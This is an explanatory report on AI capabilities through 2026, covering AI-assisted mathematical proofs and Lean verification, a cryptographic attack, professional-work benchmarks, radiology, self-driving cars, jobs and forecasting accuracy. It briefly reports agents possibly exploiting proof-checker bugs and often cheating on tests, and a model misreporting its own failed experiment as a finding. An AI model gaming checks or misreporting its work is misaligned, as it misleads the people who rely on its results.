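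Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, even after the Navier-Stokes result. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July. Claude estimated the chance at 0.05% for one 40-day period.

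Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude had failed but found a new partial result. The successful attempt relied much more on a human expert than OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes had. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude supplied many of the later steps, some in areas of mathematics that Alpöge did not know well, but an amateur with the same model might have made no progress. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

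A person might also have proved the hypothesis at about the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it has problems and is far from ready.

Within about a week of the proof coming out, betting market odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is roughly the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the jump was an overreaction.

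On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a different problem from the Poincaré conjecture on Clay's list. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof. Topologists had posed the question and developed the theory around it over several decades.

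### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematical paper leaves many small steps to the reader, and experts can take years to check a long one. A proof in Lean must include every step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program, the *kernel*, checks each proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier results, definitions and a few basic assumptions.

Lean's website gives a short example, a proof that every whole number n above 1 has a prime factor:

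1. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor.
2. Otherwise some smaller number k, greater than 1, divides n.
3. Apply the theorem to k, which gives a prime p that divides k.
4. Since p divides k and k divides n, p divides n.

If n is 60, k could be 15 and p could be 3. Step 3 uses the theorem in its own proof, which is normally a fallacy. It is legitimate here because k is always smaller than n, so the process must end. A reader will probably accept the proof at once, but Lean rejects it unless it establishes that k is smaller than n.

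The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of something other than the intended theorem.

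OpenAI's October papers show why readers should check what the Lean code states. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that had code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. The three papers it withdrew had no Lean code.

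The kernel might also have bugs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them, and that Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August. An agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, given how often agents cheat on other tests. Breitner, who works on Lean, says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including *con-leche*, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound.

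The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof within a day, after four checks:

| Question | What could go wrong | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean? | A definition is subtly wrong | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library |
| Does the code compile? | Part of it is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
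| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves something that only looks similar | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in a checker lets a false step through | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked its proof, under Breitner's supervision. Relying on con-leche alone would be worrying, but outside developers had written several of the other checkers in different programming languages. It is very unlikely that all the checkers share a bug that this proof happens to trigger.

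The proof is correct, but at 17 million lines of code it is not yet much use to a human reader. By 25 November, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a readable account with the help of AI, but his 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not itself prove. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the prize rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. This condition for awarding the money is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

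### Why these fields came first

When a computer can check answers, developers can use the check as the reward in reinforcement learning, as they do with code. The check is also useful after training, because a system can make many attempts and keep the one that passes. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

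1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Without a reliable check, someone would have to find the few correct answers among hundreds of wrong ones. A model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it every time, so more attempts help less than they would if the attempts were independent.

Checking matters even more in long arguments. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A system that checks each step can fix mistakes before building on them. Checking also lets thousands of agents work on parts of one proof without relying on each other's unverified work.

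Automatic checking explains only part of the progress. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote multi-page proofs in ordinary language, which the company described as hard to verify. Mathematics also has practical advantages for AI. For example, it needs no laboratory, so a system can test an idea in seconds, while a chemist might need weeks to test one.

Cryptography shares most of these advantages. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a design for digital signatures that even a quantum computer should not be able to forge. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher and found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's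 work. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴) times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. Nobody was using it yet, so the attack exposed no real signatures. The expert reviewers had been looking for just such a weakness, which makes this one of the clearest cases of AI outdoing specialists at their own work. But Claude worked with a person, and we can't tell from one success how many other designs it could have examined without finding anything.

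ARC-AGI-3 tests a very different ability. The player enters a game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The test belongs to a series created by Chollet, who had argued against an intelligence explosion. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

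GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 percentage points depended on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require expert knowledge, so a high score is not evidence of matching experts. It is relevant here because it tested something people found easy and models could hardly do, and most of that gap disappeared in eight months. The environments score the player automatically, so the test belongs with mathematics and code rather than with work that only a person can judge.

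### Contests are not research

Sceptics often object that contests and benchmarks are not research. Whoever sets an Olympiad problem knows that it has a solution and that a talented teenager can find it in a few hours. A researcher may spend years on a question without knowing whether any existing method can answer it. This was a good objection in 2025. Todd writes that he, too, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new insights.

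The results of 2026 answer much of the objection that models had memorised the answers. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a model could have memorised, and HAWK's reviewers had no list of its weaknesses. After OpenAI's October release, the Lean specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They were not uncritical of the technology, and also warned that rushing to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

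A better version of the objection is that companies publicise whichever famous problems suit their models. This criticism applies to the October release, in which OpenAI's model succeeded on fewer than one in ten of the problems it received, but not to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out long in advance. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. The capability has arrived without that consequence, and at a far lower level of intelligence than Bostrom imagined.

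The objection still applies to the parts of research that come before and after a proof. People chose all of these problems and stated them precisely, in some cases more than a century ago, so none of the results shows that an AI can decide which questions a field should spend ten years on. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Alpöge's description suggests that his proof contains such a connection, but Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet how useful its ideas will be elsewhere.

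It is also uncertain how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible because a wedding plan can't be tested by holding the wedding many times and choosing the best result.

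## Matching experts in everyday professional work

Most professionals do work that computers can't check the way Lean checks a proof. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but several of the best-known predictions about ordinary jobs greatly overestimated how much AI would soon be able to do.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from the two other leading AI researchers on stage.

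The ten years have passed, and radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. A single hospital is weak evidence, but the American College of Radiology also expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next thirty years.

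Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was riskier, because it would be right only if hospitals also needed fewer radiologists, and because mistakes about training take a long time to correct. A doctor who wrote about the prediction in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton made it, and eight years later was only in the second year of specialist training. If students had followed the advice, hospitals would be short of those doctors now and would need about a decade to replace them.

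Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

The best evidence on that narrower claim comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more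 false alarms.

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure of whether screening catches the harmful ones, because these cancers tend to grow faster. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it can't tell us whether AI alone would beat them. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings, as ecancer reported in January. Two readings for each of 100 mammograms make 200, and 44% fewer is

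200 × 0.56 = 112

which is still more than one reading by a radiologist for each mammogram.

Even software that read every scan perfectly would not do a radiologist's whole job, which also includes advising other doctors, performing biopsies and handling cases unlike any in the training data. Hospitals would not necessarily employ fewer radiologists, either. If AI cut the time a radiologist spends on each patient by a quarter, and cheaper, faster scans led doctors to order a third more of them, a hospital would need the same number of radiologists.

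"AI will match radiologists" can therefore mean that it will do one of their tasks, that it will do their whole job dependably, or that hospitals will stop employing them. The trial supports the first claim, but the other two need different evidence. Whether hospitals stop employing radiologists also depends on price, the law and demand for the work.

### Self-driving cars

Technology companies were just as confident about driving. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. The next year he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. None of these predictions came true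 on time.

Driving tests dependability better than almost any office job, though it is not usually considered expert work. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't correct a bad turn the way an editor can correct a bad paragraph before it is printed. Driving also involves a great many rare situations, and a company can't exclude the hard ones.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That month, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

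Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average only about three in that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

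Most people who drive much worse than a Waymo car know to stop behind a police roadblock. When a person drives through one, the police deal with that person, but if one car in a fleet does so, the others may too, because they run much the same software. A regulator therefore has good reason to restrict a whole fleet over a fault that has not yet injured anyone.

Self-driving cars arrived several years later than predicted, and they have spread city by city. Waymo's cars drive without a human at the wheel, and the available evidence suggests they drive more safely than people. But they operate only in areas the company has chosen and prepared, which is a narrower achievement than a car that can take its owner across a continent.

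### Measuring office work

For work done on a computer, researchers can give a model the same assignment as a professional and compare the results. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), did this for 44 occupations, including some in law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

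For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 at first had the highest score in 2025, at 47.6%. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% falls slightly short of equality. If a fifth of comparisons ended in a tie, a model as good as the expert would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. Experts also disagreed with each other in 29% of cases, so the result is partly a matter of taste. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

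Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used whole freelance projects instead. They bought past work from freelancers on the website Upwork and elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

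When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about 6. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate at 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of $30 per project for the original tests. The later tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Employers can use the same methods, so the new figure is a fair measure of what they could get from AI in July, but it overstates how much the models themselves improved.

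The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. An employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it.

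In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the point was hard to see.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

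| Measure | What the model does | What counts as success | Best result given here |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One well-specified task, mostly documents | Experts rate it at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it as equal to the freelancer's | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Research, writing and design work, including finding the context | Meets every requirement for an employee | 65% of requirements, but no model met the full standard (October and November 2026) |

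### Why the scores are so far apart

The newer models in the table are stronger, so comparing rows understates the differences. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and no more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, even though both benchmarks count a tie with the professional as a success and supply the information needed for the work.

Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects within the index than on the shorter ones. In software, longer tasks are usually harder for AI, which is why time horizons are a useful measure there. In other work, a model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

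The kind of work seems to matter more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, and language models are trained mostly on text. Many of the freelance projects end in a 3D model, an animation or a floor plan, so an agent has to use graphical software and judge by eye whether the result looks right. In Scale Labs' analysis of the earlier agents, where a project could fail in more than one way, 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work, some of it childlike, and 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts.

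Epoch's 65% looks much better than 15.8% because it gives partial credit. Suppose that a task has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. Its chance of meeting all ten is

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

If a model met each requirement 95% of the time, its chance of meeting them all would be about 60%. Real failures tend to occur together, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a model can meet most of a job's requirements and still almost never complete the whole job. They also suggest that success on whole jobs could rise quickly once models rarely miss a requirement.

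Epoch's score also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps a test useful, but the score will then understate how much of the original work AI has taken over.

Results also depend on which occupations are tested. Patwardhan and colleagues picked industries by their share of the American economy, then chose the mainly digital occupations within them that earn the most in total. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call selection by economic share a mistake. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they think the best models will matter most. That choice is sensible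 for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of what AI can do for the average office worker.

None of these tests has a cheap and reliable automatic marker. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, though human evaluators had given it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, made with an image generator. A judge that looks at the picture without opening the 3D file will miss how crude the model is. Developers who used such a judge as the reward in training would teach models to produce attractive pictures, so AI is harder to improve in these fields than in mathematics or code.

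### Peak and dependable performance

Someone who hires an expert expects the easy parts to go right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models are that reliable. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

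The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. But they could solve every group when given several chances, so the lower score reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Small error rates compound when every answer has to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets twenty answers in a row right only about 54% of the time. Benchmarks that report the average score, or the best of several attempts, don't show how often that happens.

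The exam is harder for models than everyday use would be. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so 86% is not an estimate of how often AI handles simple things correctly. But those five models were older, and the newer ones still failed some of the questions. Cheaper models, which a business might prefer for routine work, did much worse. The lowest consistency results were below 20%.

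Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because more reasoning cannot recover a detail the model misread at the start. This fits the low scores for freelance design and architecture, where a model has to notice that a wall is in the wrong place before it can fix it.

People are unreliable too. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists working without AI missed more than a quarter of the cancers at screening. But colleagues and employers know from long experience where people go wrong, and they arrange second readings and reviews accordingly. Users can't easily tell what to check when a model proves a difficult theorem and then miscounts coffee mugs.

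Checking also costs money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every freelance project, and clients could accept 15.8% of the results, each acceptable one would cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

before anyone had paid a person to sort the good from the bad. The freelancers charged $633 on average. If clients could tell in advance which projects would succeed, they would pay at most $150 for each and send the others to a freelancer. Dependability can therefore be worth more to an employer than a higher average score, and a fairly capable model may save very little until its failures are either rare or predictable.

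### Jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He was warning of a possibility, and the period he gave runs until May 2030. His warning was about AI replacing workers, which requires employers to act as well as models to improve.

Researchers usually look for an effect on employment by comparing the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where it could do the most tasks, with the least exposed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed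 occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations.

Those two findings are consistent if employers adjust by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing the ones they have. A company with 1,000 employees might normally replace the 100 who leave each year. If it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 5% in the first year, but people looking for a first job there find half as many openings. The change would hardly show in national employment totals at first.

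Statistics Canada researchers were more sceptical. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that they had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must explain at least the decline in those jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Comparing occupations controls for causes that affect them all equally, but not for a slump that hits software firms and other employers exposed to AI hardest.

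AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start office careers, at least in the United States, but these studies show nothing close to the loss of half of all entry-level jobs. A 19% gap in the most exposed occupations is large for the people affected, but those occupations are only part of office work. The gap is also relative to other young workers, so it may include people who found different jobs. The period covered by the warning has more than three years left, and most of the data describe employers using models weaker than today's.

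OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, describes demand for freelancers moving between kinds of work, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Freelancers might be expected to lose work first, since a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anybody. Both companies benefit from the study's conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't rule out losses among illustrators or translators. But that growth does suggest that clients who use AI still pay people to direct it and finish the work.

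A machine may be able to do a job but cost too much to be worth using, as physical work shows most clearly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Automating desk work doesn't require cheaper robots, so if language models become dependable, employers could replace office workers much sooner than cleaners or builders.

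## How well different forecasters did

Since 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have made forecasts about AI's progress with specific dates and numbers, and enough of these can now be checked to compare the groups. Most groups underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Some forecasts overestimated AI's wider effects, while others underestimated them.

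### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about eight times as many as the first. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers from 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

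These dates depend heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the date for tasks. But *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) points out that the researchers surveyed in 2016 answered 2138, 77 years later than their date for tasks. In 2023 the gap was still more than 60 years.

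Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a time or a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives both sets of answers from the 2023 survey. Researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do every task gave a median of 20 years. Others were asked for the probability within 20 years, and their median was 30%, rather than the 50% that would have matched the first group's answer.

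Adamczewski combines all the answers into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the individual researchers gave it less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Adamczewski also finds that the date for tasks, which is earlier, has received far more publicity than the date for occupations.

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to check. By Alexander's count, as of mid-2023, researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected six of them too early and six too late, which looks like excellent judgement. Researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse with the same list. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

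Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. If "hard but possible" always means about six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, about halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. The good results of 2016 were therefore probably partly luck.

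### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasters' predictions for 30 June 2022 with the results.

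| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. Their forecasts were better for a video benchmark, and slightly too optimistic for a test of image recognition on pictures altered to cause errors.

The miss on MATH depended on timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, underestimated progress even with a later deadline. Steinhardt had also paid it about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and it gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best score that year would be lower than the one AI reached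 in 2022.

The next year Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within what he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU.

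The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

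| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still less than 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving surprisingly fast, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

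Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, or even one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change works well for those questions, but badly in a field where scores can rise sevenfold in a year.

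AI has nearly caught up with professionals at forecasting itself. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance and is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still took the top four individual places.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

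A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, drew very different respondents, most of them through its newsletter and social media. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time, so later respondents had better information. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad.

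These respondents were more accurate about benchmarks than the superforecasters of 2022 had been. Epoch AI scored their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
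| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted scores no better than those who expected such machines later. Someone who predicts next year's scores well can still be wrong about what those scores will lead to.

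The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists and economists, and of the general public. Superforecasters also take part. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it has begun to repeat earlier questions, which will show how the panel's views change as AI changes.

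Many of the panel's early forecasts already look too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming-contest problems. Todd, a panel member, predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

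Most forecasters also expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

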